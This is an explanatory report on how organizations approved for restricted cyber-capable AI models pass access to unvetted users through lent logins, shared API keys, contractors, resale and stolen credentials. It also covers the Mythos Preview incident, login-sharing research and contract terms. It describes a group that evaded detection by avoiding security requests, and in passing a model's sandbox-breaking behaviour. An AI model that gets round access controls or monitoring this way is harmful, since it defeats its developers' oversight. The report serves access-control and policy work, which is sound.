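# Credential Sharing and Unvetted Users Inside Organizations Approved for Restricted AI Models

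## How access to restricted models is granted, and how it can pass to others

Most people who use an AI model open an account and get the same version with the same safeguards. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, built up a second kind of access. They reserve some models, or versions that refuse fewer requests, for users they have approved. These are restricted models, and the approved users are usually companies or public bodies.

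In organization-level vetting, the developer checks that a company exists, what it does and why it wants the model, then relies on an administrator inside the company to let particular people in. This is practical because the developer does not know its customers' staff, but a credential (anything a system accepts as proof of the right to enter) can end up with an unvetted user, someone whom nobody checked or named. If the holder hands it over willingly, that is credential sharing. An unvetted user can also get in without sharing, through an account that an administrator set up correctly for the wrong person.

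### Why developers restrict some models

So far the restrictions mostly cover computer security and, to a lesser extent, biology. The usual reason, as in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), is that the skills security teams use to find and fix software flaws also let attackers exploit them. Blocking the subject for everyone would leave defenders without the tool, so the developer blocks most of it by default and lifts the block for people it has reason to trust.

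The current policy took shape around one model, Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. It also acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

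A week later Anthropic released a Mythos-level model anyway, with new safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, the public model, Fable 5, and the restricted one, Mythos 5, were the same underlying model. Fable passed risky requests to a weaker model, while Mythos answered more of them itself, for a small vetted group. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the November versions are related in the same way. In these cases the restriction depends on an account's permissions, so someone with a login to an approved account can get around it without stealing the model.

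Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), published in October, describes a test that shows how much difference an approved login makes. Anthropic gave its Opus 5.5 model ten challenges that require planning and carrying out a cyber operation in several stages, with five attempts at each, and changed only the model's permissions between runs. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the permissions of the program's lowest tier, they blocked 46 at some point, and four succeeded. With those of the middle tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. These are the company's own figures for one model, and they do not measure what an untrained person would manage.

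### Two current programs

OpenAI's program, called Daybreak or Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on several general-purpose models. Red extends this to more general-purpose models, including the flagship Astra, and adds models specialized for security. Every Red organization is eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval.

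Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. The company created it on October 6, 2026 by merging Project Glasswing with an older, single-level program also called the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the new program's three tiers. In the table below, penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, a red team is the group that plays the attacker, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

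| Program | Tier | Work it opens | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak | Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of patches | Organizations and individuals |
| Daybreak | Red | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Organizations only |
| Cyber Verification Program | Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals |
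| Cyber Verification Program | Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Organizations only, up to 75 users |
| Cyber Verification Program | Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations only, up to 25 users |

Anthropic takes one application per organization, which an account owner or administrator must submit. In early October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* stated that administrators "can designate seats for the program". Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for the top tier, but members of Project Glasswing moved into it without a new review for the models they already used.

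The program has changed several times since. At first Anthropic placed each applicant in the highest tier that the evidence supported. Applicants now choose a tier, and those who ask for a higher one can work in a lower one while they wait. Anthropic also now accepts applications for certain customer products, which it did not do in October. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Anthropic released a new Mythos model in November, again for approved users. On November 30, Anthropic made that model available to verified public-sector teams through Amazon's cloud region for US government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). From December 15, even users in the lowest tier must stop using API keys, the secret strings that let a program call a model.

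### From the developer to the person at the keyboard

Between the developer's decision and an actual request there are two further steps, and in both of them the customer does the choosing.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a process that begins with an intake form. Persona, an identity-verification firm, then emails the company's contact to confirm the business, and OpenAI makes its own checks before confirming which tier, models and users the approval covers. Approval alone changes nothing for employees, because the controls are off by default. For people who sign in to ChatGPT or to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, an owner of the company's workspace switches Daybreak on for a role and assigns people to that role. For programs that use the API, an owner of the company's API organization switches it on for a project. The two settings are independent. A person who signs in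 to Codex through ChatGPT must also turn on a toggle before making a request, while someone who signs in with an API key has whatever access the key's project allows.

Anthropic issues its approval as a grant to the organization. In the Claude Console, the company's site for API customers, an administrator attaches the grant to a workspace and adds the approved users to that workspace, as Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes. Enterprise plan customers attach the grant to a role instead. On the smaller Team plan, access turns on automatically for every user, and the organization cannot limit it to some of them. A new hire on a Team plan with Defense Access can therefore use the restricted version on their first day without anyone deciding that they should.

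The word "workspace" means different things in the two companies' products. At OpenAI it means the customer's ChatGPT environment, with its members and owners. In the Claude Console it means a subdivision of the customer's account, which is closer to what OpenAI calls a project. In both companies' API products, the default subdivision of a new account cannot have the special access. An administrator has to create or choose another, which keeps the grant from accidentally spreading to all of the customer's traffic.

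Access ultimately reaches either a person with a seat or a program with a credential, and the developer learns different things in each case.

A seat is an account assigned to one named person within an organization's subscription. According to OpenAI's *Managing members, workspace roles, and seats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, the features a person can use depend on the seat type, the plan and the permissions. A request from a seat reaches the developer with a name or email address and a sign-in. This gives the developer more information than the other two routes do, but it identifies the account, not the person typing. Anthropic also uses "seat" for a place under the caps of its two higher tiers, where every administrator of the organization counts toward the cap, whether or not they do security work.

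The developer learns less from an API key about who is using the model. The key belongs to an organization and to one project or workspace, and it works for whoever holds it unless further limits apply. A single key may serve one engineer's script or a server that relays questions from an entire department. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) introduces a newer alternative that replaces the fixed key with short-lived credentials. These give the developer better grounds to believe that a request comes from the stated program, but the developer still does not learn which person started it.

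The third route is through a reseller, usually a large cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The customer still needs the developer's approval. Anthropic asks the customer to link its cloud account in a verification portal by entering the account, project or subscription ID and running a command that proves administrative control. This step does not name any individual. Users' identities stay in the customer's own cloud settings, and what reaches the developer depends on the reseller. On one of Google's services, the customer has to switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic has limited the program there to customers exempt from its data-retention rules. A developer that sells through a cloud company may therefore know very little beyond which customer's account made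 a request.

### Five routes by which access spreads

The simplest way for access to pass to someone else is a login lent for convenience. A colleague with an urgent job has no seat, so the holder signs in for them or gives them the password. Caps make this more tempting. If an organization with 25 places in the top tier goes over that limit, Anthropic suspends access for every workspace until the organization is back under it. The administrator probably doesn't know about the loan, and the developer sees a familiar account doing more or less familiar work. The holder could refuse to share, but a better remedy is for the administrator to make a proper seat easy to get. Anthropic does not ask for a new application when an organization adds people within its cap.

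When a team shares an account, lending is the normal arrangement. A group of analysts may use one login for the security desk, or copy one API key into their own tools. The whole team knows, and often the administrator set it up that way. The developer counts one seat or one key, so more than 75 people can use the model under a 75-user limit. The developer may suspect sharing from the volume or hours of use, but only the administrator can fix it, by issuing separate accounts. A related arrangement is the gateway, a server inside the organization that forwards many people's requests under one key. This can be legitimate, and if the gateway records who sent each request, the organization can trace requests to individuals even though the developer cannot.

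Contractors and subsidiaries can gain access without anyone sharing a credential. For example, a manager brings in an outside tester, an administrator creates an account for them on the company's email domain, and the tester signs in with a credential issued in their own name, passing every technical check. This still breaks Anthropic's rules, under which the testing firm should apply for itself, and OpenAI limits Daybreak to approved internal users. The manager, administrator and tester all know about the arrangement, but perhaps none of them knows it breaks a rule.

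Anthropic lets organizations in its two higher tiers add only people from the team named in the application. But it asks an in-house red team for its name, its lead and an approximate headcount, not a list of members. Too many seats for the headcount would stand out, but one contractor among forty employees would not. Anthropic's approval does not carry over from one account organization to another, but an "organization" here is an account, not a legal entity. If a parent company adds a subsidiary's staff to its own account, Anthropic has no obvious sign that a second company is involved. The account's administrator is best placed to stop this, provided that someone has told them whom the approval covers.

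Access passes furthest from the people the developer approved through resale and pass-through, when an approved organization builds the restricted model into a service for its clients, openly or under its own brand. OpenAI prohibits resale, proxying and embedding under Daybreak. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service provided to customers and removes organizations that skip this step. Neither company bans every way for customers to benefit from the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model, and that the risk is much lower when the user receives only a specific product of its work, such as a patch. Anthropic therefore accepts applications for services in which the approved firm's own staff run the model and deliver finished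 reports, and for defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It does not yet accept products in which customers write prompts themselves. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its own code scanner, through which Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the program, according to Help Net Security.

Unapproved pass-through is a business decision, so the people who run the product know about it, and the firm's management could end it. The clients may not know which model they are using. The developer sees one organization sending requests about many unrelated systems, which is easier to notice than a borrowed password if the developer keeps and reviews the requests. Anthropic requires data retention in the program partly to monitor for misuse, except for some organizations that already had an exemption.

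The last route is a stolen or leaked credential. An intruder copies a key from a compromised machine, or an employee publishes code with the key still in it. Neither is credential sharing, because the holder never agreed to let anyone else use the key. At first, people inside the organization may not know. The administrator can cancel the credential and the developer can block it, but each has to notice the problem first, and only an expiry date limits the damage in the meantime. Until December 15, Anthropic accepts API keys in its lowest tier only if they expire within seven days.

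Stolen and shared credentials can look the same in usage records. Either may be used from an unfamiliar place or at an odd hour, for tasks its holder does not normally do. The holder's explanation may not settle the question, since someone who shared a password has a reason to say it was stolen. An administrator can cancel the credential without knowing which happened, but needs to find out before blaming the holder.

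## How access has spread in practice, and how often people share logins

In the best-documented case of outsiders using a restricted model, they gained access through a company that evaluated models for Anthropic, not through a customer Anthropic had admitted. The case shows how fast access can spread, but a single event cannot show how often people at approved organizations share their logins. The closest evidence on that comes from hospitals, police departments and ordinary offices.

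### The Mythos Preview case

Almost everything public about the case comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on April 21, two weeks after Anthropic announced the model. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. According to The Next Web, the group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little reason to doubt that some outsiders had access. The evidence for how they got it is weaker, because most other outlets retold Bloomberg's article without their own sources.

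Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) carried Anthropic's statement on the day of the story. A week later, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), a state body that passes threat information to public agencies, issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), which contains the only account of an outcome. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* gives the background, describing an earlier data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to give feedback on AI models.

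| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 7 | Attackers take data from Mercor | Tom's Hardware |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for a limited group of companies | Anthropic |
| April 7 | Members of a private online forum start using the model | Bloomberg, from its unnamed source |
| April 7 to 21 | They keep using it regularly, though not for security work | Bloomberg, from the same source |
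| April 21 | The story appears, and Anthropic states that it is investigating | Bloomberg and Reuters |
| April 28 | California's bulletin states that Anthropic has revoked the access | Cal-CSIC |

The forum was a private channel on the chat service Discord, whose members collected information about unreleased AI models. They used details from the Mercor breach and their knowledge of Anthropic's earlier models to guess where the new one was hosted. A group called Lapsus$ had broken into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that other attackers had already compromised. Lapsus$ allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including job candidates' personal information, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor. The leak helped the forum's members work out where to look, but they got in through someone who already had access, so Tom's Hardware went too far in concluding that Anthropic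 was breached because Mercor was.

Anthropic confirmed much less than the press reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to the model through "one of our third-party vendor environments." SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) added that the company had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic made this statement in the first days of its investigation and did not specify how many people were involved, how long they had had access, or what part the contractor played.

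The Cal-CSIC bulletin gives the number of intruders as three, which it attributes to public reporting, and states that Anthropic had revoked their access and reported no other access control concerns. The revocation is plausible, since Anthropic would be unlikely to leave the route open once it was in the news. But the bulletin is second-hand, and its listed sources include press coverage of the incident but no Anthropic statement about it. It also dates the model's release to April 14 instead of April 7. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on April 23 that the group still had access, but it was relaying the article from two days earlier, so the two accounts do not really conflict.

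Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. Nobody has publicly named the vendor, as Jungco noted at the time in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before a journalist called. According to SiliconANGLE, Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, and the company does not seem to have addressed the claim.

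The only account of how the group used the model comes from the group itself. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that they used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. The members reportedly avoided security work so that Anthropic would not notice them. If so, their restraint is poor evidence of good intentions, and a reviewer who searched only for dangerous requests would have missed them.

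### Where the failure lay

The reports agree that one person connected the group to the vendor, but they differ on what that person did. SiliconANGLE and The Decoder report that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* says less specifically that the group "relied on the expertise" of someone with permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for a third-party company. According to Tom's Hardware, the worker accessed the model first and then gave others access. *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, refers to "compromised" contractor credentials, which suggests theft. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* is the most cautious, saying only that the contractor's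 employee facilitated the breach "at least in part".

These differences matter because the case counts as credential sharing only if the employee gave other members a login. If the employee signed in personally and ran requests for the group, the employee misused the access but did not share a credential. If someone took the login without the employee's agreement, it was theft. In most accounts the employee was a member of the forum, which makes simple theft the least likely of the three, but no account establishes which one happened.

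Two separate controls seem to have failed. The first was the vendor's control over who used its access, and the second was control over which models an account could reach. The contractor's employee had permission to evaluate some Anthropic models, but the account apparently also worked on one the employee had no assignment to test. This is an inference from reports that the group had to guess where the model was, which means that probably nobody had told the employee to use it. Checking the employee more thoroughly would not have fixed this second failure, but limiting which models the account could reach might have, even with a willing insider.

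Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security firm Acalvio, put the blame in a similar place when he told SiliconANGLE that the release had failed "at its weakest link". David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access to the model. His reasoning may well be right about customers in general, but it does not explain this leak. As far as anyone has reported, the group got in through a supplier that needed access to do its work for Anthropic, not through Apple, Microsoft or any other company admitted to Project Glasswing. The supplier may never have gone through the program's vetting.

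The lesson of the case is that a developer should apply its access rules to its own evaluators and contractors. The case provides very little evidence, good or bad, about the approved organizations. Cal-CSIC drew a similar lesson for public agencies, counting vendor portals and preview environments among the risks of sharing a powerful model with outside partners.

The other well-known dispute over Mythos access involved an approved organization but no borrowed login. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that US officials had become concerned about a South Korean telecommunications company to which Anthropic had granted access. Anthropic revoked that access. Tom's Hardware identified the company as SK Telecom, which had joined Project Glasswing in the June expansion. SK Telecom had seven employees in China and about $1.9 million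 in revenue there in 2024, but officials were worried about its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. Giving every user a personal seat and a hardware key would not have changed that objection.

### How often people share logins

Hospitals are the best place to look for a rate of login sharing, because privacy rules require each staff member to have a separate account and researchers have asked staff whether they follow those rules.

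*Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (Hassidim and colleagues, 2017) reports an online survey that asked medical staff whether they had ever obtained a colleague's password. Of the 299 people who answered, 220 (73.6 percent) said they had. All 45 residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, said yes, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses. Only 171 people estimated how many times it had happened, and their average was 4.75.

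The 73.6 percent figure counts people who had borrowed a password at least once in however long they had worked, so it does not measure the share of logins used by the wrong person on a given day. Someone who borrowed a password five times in three years of about 230 working days each would be counted, despite having borrowed on fewer than one working day in a hundred. The sample was also made up of people who chose to answer, and the survey counted borrowers rather than lenders, although one colleague can lend a password to a whole ward.

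The questionnaire could not show how people share access on a normal shift. Koppel, Smith, Blythe and colleagues (2015), in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, shadowed clinicians, and spoke to 19 security experts and IT managers. They found passwords on notes stuck to equipment, whole units that used one password for a device, and some clinicians who left their sessions open for the next person as a professional courtesy. The researchers were looking for workarounds and did not estimate a percentage, so their examples don't show how common sharing is. A survey about passwords misses some of this sharing, because a person who uses a colleague's open session never obtains a password.

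Outside medicine, *Normal and Easy* (Song, Faklaris, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reports two surveys of account sharing in workplaces. The researchers concluded that sharing was a norm in modern offices, not just a workaround. People shared accounts because it kept joint work in one place, but they complained that they could not tell who had done what, got in each other's way when two people used the account at once, and found it hard to take access back. Administrators have much the same complaints about shared seats on restricted models, where more is at stake.

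Access can pass between two people who have both undergone background checks. In *Feds Used Local Cop's Password to Do Immigration Surveillance With Flock Cameras* (2025), 404 Media reported that a federal Drug Enforcement Administration agent had used the login of a police officer in Palos Heights, Illinois, to search a database run by Flock, a company whose roadside cameras read license plates. The searches concerned immigration, and Illinois law forbids police to share such data for that purpose. The police department said the officer had not known, and it changed the password.

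If the officer really did not know, this was not credential sharing in the strict sense, though it may have begun as sharing if the agent learned the password during earlier joint work. Either way, the local department had accepted certain limits on how it used the data, but the agent worked for an agency with other priorities. The same thing could happen when a subsidiary or a visiting consultant uses an approved organization's seat. The person may be competent and honest but still be working for a purpose the developer never approved.

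### Why people lend a login

Urgency is the most sympathetic reason for sharing a login. Koppel and colleagues subtitled their paper "You Want My Password or a Dead Patient?", which is how the choice can look to someone working on a hospital ward. Security teams have emergencies too. An analyst dealing with a live intrusion at night, who can't get an account until an administrator wakes up, has a strong argument for borrowing a colleague's.

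Slow enrollment causes sharing even when nobody is in a hurry. Hospital staff told Hassidim and colleagues that they shared logins because, among other reasons, they had no account of their own or their account lacked the permissions their work required. The researchers concluded that a strict rule requiring unique logins may lead to more sharing if the organization is slow to issue them. A customer that completes the developer's process in a week but then takes a month to assign roles creates the same conditions.

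Seat limits have a similar effect. Two people who share one seat to stay under Anthropic's caps may believe they are keeping to the limit, since the number of accounts has not changed.

Helpfulness and habit account for much of the rest. Refusing a colleague is awkward, and lending a login usually has no visible consequence. The request can also come from someone whose job makes it seem routine. In a February 2014 memo, the National Security Agency told the US Congress that one of its civilian employees had typed his password at the computer of Edward Snowden, the contractor who later gave the agency's documents to journalists. Snowden had asked him to do so and captured the password without his knowledge. Both men had passed far stricter checks than any AI developer applies to its customers' staff.

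The forum members in the Mythos case seem to have had another motive, which hospital surveys would not pick up. They were curious about a model that was famous because few people could use it. Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had been "effectively a challenge", like a contest won by claiming access. Someone who gets friends into a restricted model gains status with them, while a nurse who lends a login gains little more than a colleague's thanks. This motive may fade as models of similar ability become public, but it will be strongest in the first days after a launch, when an organization's controls are newest.

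### How far these rates apply to AI models

There appears to be no published measurement of how often people at approved organizations share access to a restricted model. The developers could best measure this because they hold the sign-in records, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have released a figure. Most existing figures for AI concern theft. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, described attackers who hijack companies' AI accounts and resell the access, costing some victims more than $100,000 in a day. There are also counts of API keys leaked in public code. Neither kind of figure includes colleagues who borrow a seat with permission, because they cause no unusual bill and don't appear in a public leak.

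Some differences suggest that people share logins less often for restricted AI models than they do in hospitals. Ward staff share computers and move between them all day, while a security engineer normally works on one machine, logged in to their own accounts. A clinician without a login may be unable to do the job at all, but an engineer without a seat can often use the public version of the model for most of the work. Approved organizations also risk more by allowing sharing, because the developer can remove the whole organization from the program.

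People also have less need to borrow a login for a model than for patient records, because they can ask a colleague with access to run a request and send back the answer. This is probably common, but nobody would record it as a shared login. It is less risky than lending a login, since an approved person reads the request and the reply and can refuse. The difference shrinks if the colleague pastes in requests without reviewing them.

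Other differences suggest that sharing could be more common with restricted models than in hospitals. The caps create a shortage that hospitals mostly do not have, and the special versions are most useful during incidents, when people have the least patience with enrollment. A team can also use a copied API key every day, whereas a borrowed hospital password tends to solve one problem at a time. The residents in the hospital survey are perhaps the closest match to a security team's junior staff, who have demanding work and incomplete permissions. The residents reported the highest rate, although 45 people are too few to rely on.

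Even a rate far below the hospital figure would matter to a developer. If each user had a 2 percent chance of lending a login in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one user did so would be about 40 percent (1 − 0.98²⁵) in an organization with 25 users and about 78 percent in one with 75. The 2 percent is an assumption, not a measurement, and the independence is unrealistic. Sharing tends to run in teams, where a lead allows it or a missing seat affects everyone. This clustering makes the chance for any one organization lower than these figures, but where sharing occurs, it probably involves several people.

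## Write down who may use the model

An administrator can't recognize an unvetted user without a record of who may use the model. The company's name on an application isn't enough, because a large company also works through subsidiaries, agency staff, outsourced services and freelancers, and many of the people involved consider themselves part of it. The developers' contracts settle only some of these cases, so the administrator should read the contracts before creating any accounts and ask about any cases that remain unclear.

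### OpenAI's Participant Addendum

An organization that joins Daybreak accepts the Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, which OpenAI adds to its general agreement with the customer. In August 2026 the addendum had six clauses and three terms for government work. The application form has since become OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, which opens with a question about government work. OpenAI may have changed the clauses too, so an applicant should save the text it signs.

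Under the contract, the customer is the entity the applicant names on the form. If a corporate group names its holding company but its security team works for a subsidiary bank, the wrong company may hold the approval.

Under clause 1, the customer warrants that its answers on the form are true and must tell OpenAI about material changes. The customer also commits a material breach if it fails to report in writing that "any information" on the form has changed, which, read literally, includes a new contact person as well as a new owner. Under the general agreement, OpenAI can end the contract if the customer doesn't fix a material breach within thirty days.

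Clause 2 allows the customer to use the program only to enable "its own personnel" to do legitimate, defensive and authorized security work. Clause 3 prohibits cyber abuse, such as breaking into systems or stealing data, and assistance to sanctioned entities and known malicious actors. An approved employee can therefore break the addendum by doing ordinary work for one of these prohibited parties.

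Clause 4 matters most to an administrator. OpenAI defines "Approved Access Credentials" there as the organization ID, the API keys and the specific end-user IDs it has approved. The organization ID identifies the customer's account, and an end-user ID identifies one person's. The customer may give access only to personnel with a valid need, so a job in the security department isn't enough. The customer is also responsible for all activity under these credentials, with no exception for borrowed or stolen ones, and must report suspected unauthorized use immediately.

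The same clause bars the customer from sharing the approved credentials with third parties, and from sharing or selling access to the capabilities behind them "without OpenAI's express prior written consent". The consent wording comes at the end of the second ban and may not apply to the first. On the stricter reading, OpenAI can agree to let an outside firm use the model, but the firm's staff must have their own credentials. A customer that follows the stricter reading complies either way.

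These bans concern outsiders. A separate rule in the general agreement bars a customer from sharing one person's login among several users, so two analysts can't use one account even if both are approved. The version of OpenAI's agreement that the US General Services Administration approved for government buyers in April 2026 has the same rule.

Clause 5 lets OpenAI suspend access or demand more documents. Clause 6 makes the customer cover what OpenAI owes to a third party because someone used the approved credentials in breach of the addendum. Government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to this are exempt. The general agreement caps most liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but that cap doesn't protect the customer under the addendum, so lending a login could cost a company far more than its subscription.

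### Extra terms for government work

OpenAI's terms for its separate government approval define permitted users by the mission they support. Users must be doing lawful defensive work for an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that a government has validated. The terms rule out offensive operations, resale, customer-facing products and general corporate security.

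Contractors, system integrators and security vendors may use the model, but only to support the approved scope. A defense contractor could use it to protect a ministry's network, but using the same account to protect its own offices would break the terms. Administrators at such firms have to keep the two kinds of work separate even when the same engineers do both.

### Whose work counts as internal

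Both developers limit access to a customer's internal security work, so even an approved user can misuse the model by doing other work with it. OpenAI describes the permitted work as that of the customer's "own authorized team". It excludes customer-facing traffic, security services that the customer offers to others, and product features that pass on outsiders' requests. Companies that want to serve outsiders can look into the separate Daybreak Partner Program.

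OpenAI says a customer may test systems it doesn't own if it has explicit permission. A bank could probably use Daybreak to test a supplier's system if the supplier agreed, because the bank would be protecting itself. A consultancy that tested the same system for a fee would be offering a security service, which the internal-use rule excludes.

Anthropic defines internal use by the systems involved. It covers security work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers bug bounty research, in which people look for flaws in other companies' software for a reward, as long as no client commissioned the work. External use means security work for customers or for "a product they use", and it needs separate approval. The categories Anthropic lists under that phrase are all services and products that use Claude, so it doesn't include every product with customers. A bank's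 staff can therefore use the restricted model to find flaws in the bank's own mobile app, but the bank needs further approval before it builds the model into the app.

Neither rule bans all sharing of results. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier position and allowed users of its Mythos model to share information about cyber threats with others who might have the same vulnerabilities. An internal policy should also distinguish sharing findings from sharing access, or staff may withhold a warning that a supplier needs. Running prompts for an outsider is harder to classify, because it arguably shares access to the model's capabilities.

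### What "personnel" leaves open

OpenAI doesn't define "personnel" or "third parties" in the addendum. Its *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, take priority over the general agreement where the two conflict, but they don't define "personnel" either and contain no terms on Daybreak.

The general agreement is more permissive toward corporate groups. OpenAI's May 2025 version defined an affiliate as any person or entity that controls the customer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Affiliates could use the customer's account, in the same workspace and under the same organization ID, and the customer was responsible for what they did. An affiliate that wanted to keep its use separate signed its own order form and received its own workspace. The agreement's "End Users" could include consultants, agents and the employees of affiliates.

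OpenAI has since revised the agreement, but a copy from August 19, 2026 still included the sentence on liability for affiliates. The copy appears in *OpenAI Business Terms* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

"Its own" personnel seems better read narrowly, to exclude a subsidiary's engineers. Clause 2 sets a specific limit on a special kind of access, and a specific term normally prevails over a general one. "Its own" would also add little if it covered everyone whom the general agreement lets onto the account. A customer could still argue that a subsidiary's engineers are its own personnel, since the addendum forms part of an agreement that already admits them.

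The government terms could support either side. OpenAI mentions contractors there but not in the main clauses, which may mean that the main clauses exclude them. Or OpenAI may have assumed that the main clauses already included contractors and wanted to restrict what they did.

The word "personnel" doesn't help much on its own, because companies use it very differently. In Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement*, which covers the company's own suppliers, "Personnel" includes a contractor's employees and agents, its subcontractors and the subcontractors' agents. That definition doesn't apply to other companies' contracts, but it shows how broadly a contract can define the term.

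Anthropic's program grants access by account, which it calls a Claude organization, and, in the higher tiers, by named team. In September, under the older version of the program, an approval notice from Anthropic (2026) tied access to one organization ID or the matching cloud account. A company's Claude account and its Claude Console account are separate organizations, so a company that wants the restricted model in both must apply twice.

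Anthropic describes the intended users of Defense Access as security teams and other "employees" who regularly do security work, but doesn't say whether a long-term contractor counts as an employee. An archived version of Anthropic's commercial terms defines "Users" as the customer's "customers or other end users", which doesn't separate staff from contractors either.

### Owners and locations

A subsidiary can also fall outside the approval because of who owns it or where it is. In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to exclude companies controlled by owners in places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that firms from those places had kept using Anthropic's services through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. The law in those places can force such firms to share data or cooperate with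 intelligence services, wherever the subsidiary operates.

Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that the restriction applies to organizations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. Indirect ownership can be hard to count. Suppose a Chinese firm owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a software house in Singapore. The Chinese firm has a majority at each step, but its share of the software house is only 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6). "Directly or indirectly" could mean either a majority at each step or a majority of the final share. Anthropic's concern is control, which favors excluding the software house.

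The rule depends on who owns a company, not what the company owns. A European bank's subsidiary in Shanghai passes the ownership test because its majority owner is European, but it still can't use the service because Anthropic doesn't permit use in China. A joint venture outside China that is 51 percent owned by a Chinese company fails the test, even if the bank runs it day to day. The rule wouldn't have settled the dispute over SK Telecom, which was about business in China, not Chinese owners.

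OpenAI's general agreement of May 2025 has no matching ownership threshold. It bars customers and their users from using the service outside supported countries, or for the benefit of embargoed countries or anyone on US restricted-party lists. An approved employee who travels to an unsupported country therefore can't use the service there.

### A bank sorts its people

Imagine a European bank that has applied in its own name to both programs. It has 60 security staff, 12 of whom form an in-house red team. Its wholly owned IT subsidiary abroad maintains its servers. An outside firm monitors its networks at night, and two freelancers test its systems twice a year. The bank also sells business customers a tool that scans their websites for flaws, and it wants to use the restricted model in that tool.

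| Group | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| 60 security staff | Permitted for those with a valid need (clauses 2 and 4) | Permitted in Defense Access; only the named team in Red Team Access |
| IT subsidiary abroad | Unclear (clause 2 of the addendum against section 1.4 of the general agreement); barred in an unsupported country (section 16.12) | Needs its own application if it has its own Claude organization; unclear if it shares the bank's |
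| Monitoring firm | Needs written consent (clause 4) | Unclear on the bank's approval; permitted if the firm has its own approvals |
| Two freelance testers | Unclear (clause 2) | Barred from the bank's Red Team Access (rule on outside testers) |
| Website scanner for customers | Barred (internal-use rule) | Needs separate approval; barred if customers can prompt the model |

The 60 staff fit under Anthropic's cap of 75 for Red Team Access, but that doesn't entitle the bank to 60 seats. If the application named the red team of 12, only those 12 may have that tier. The other 48 can use Defense Access, which has no default limit. OpenAI's addendum sets no cap, but the bank must still be able to explain why each user needs access.

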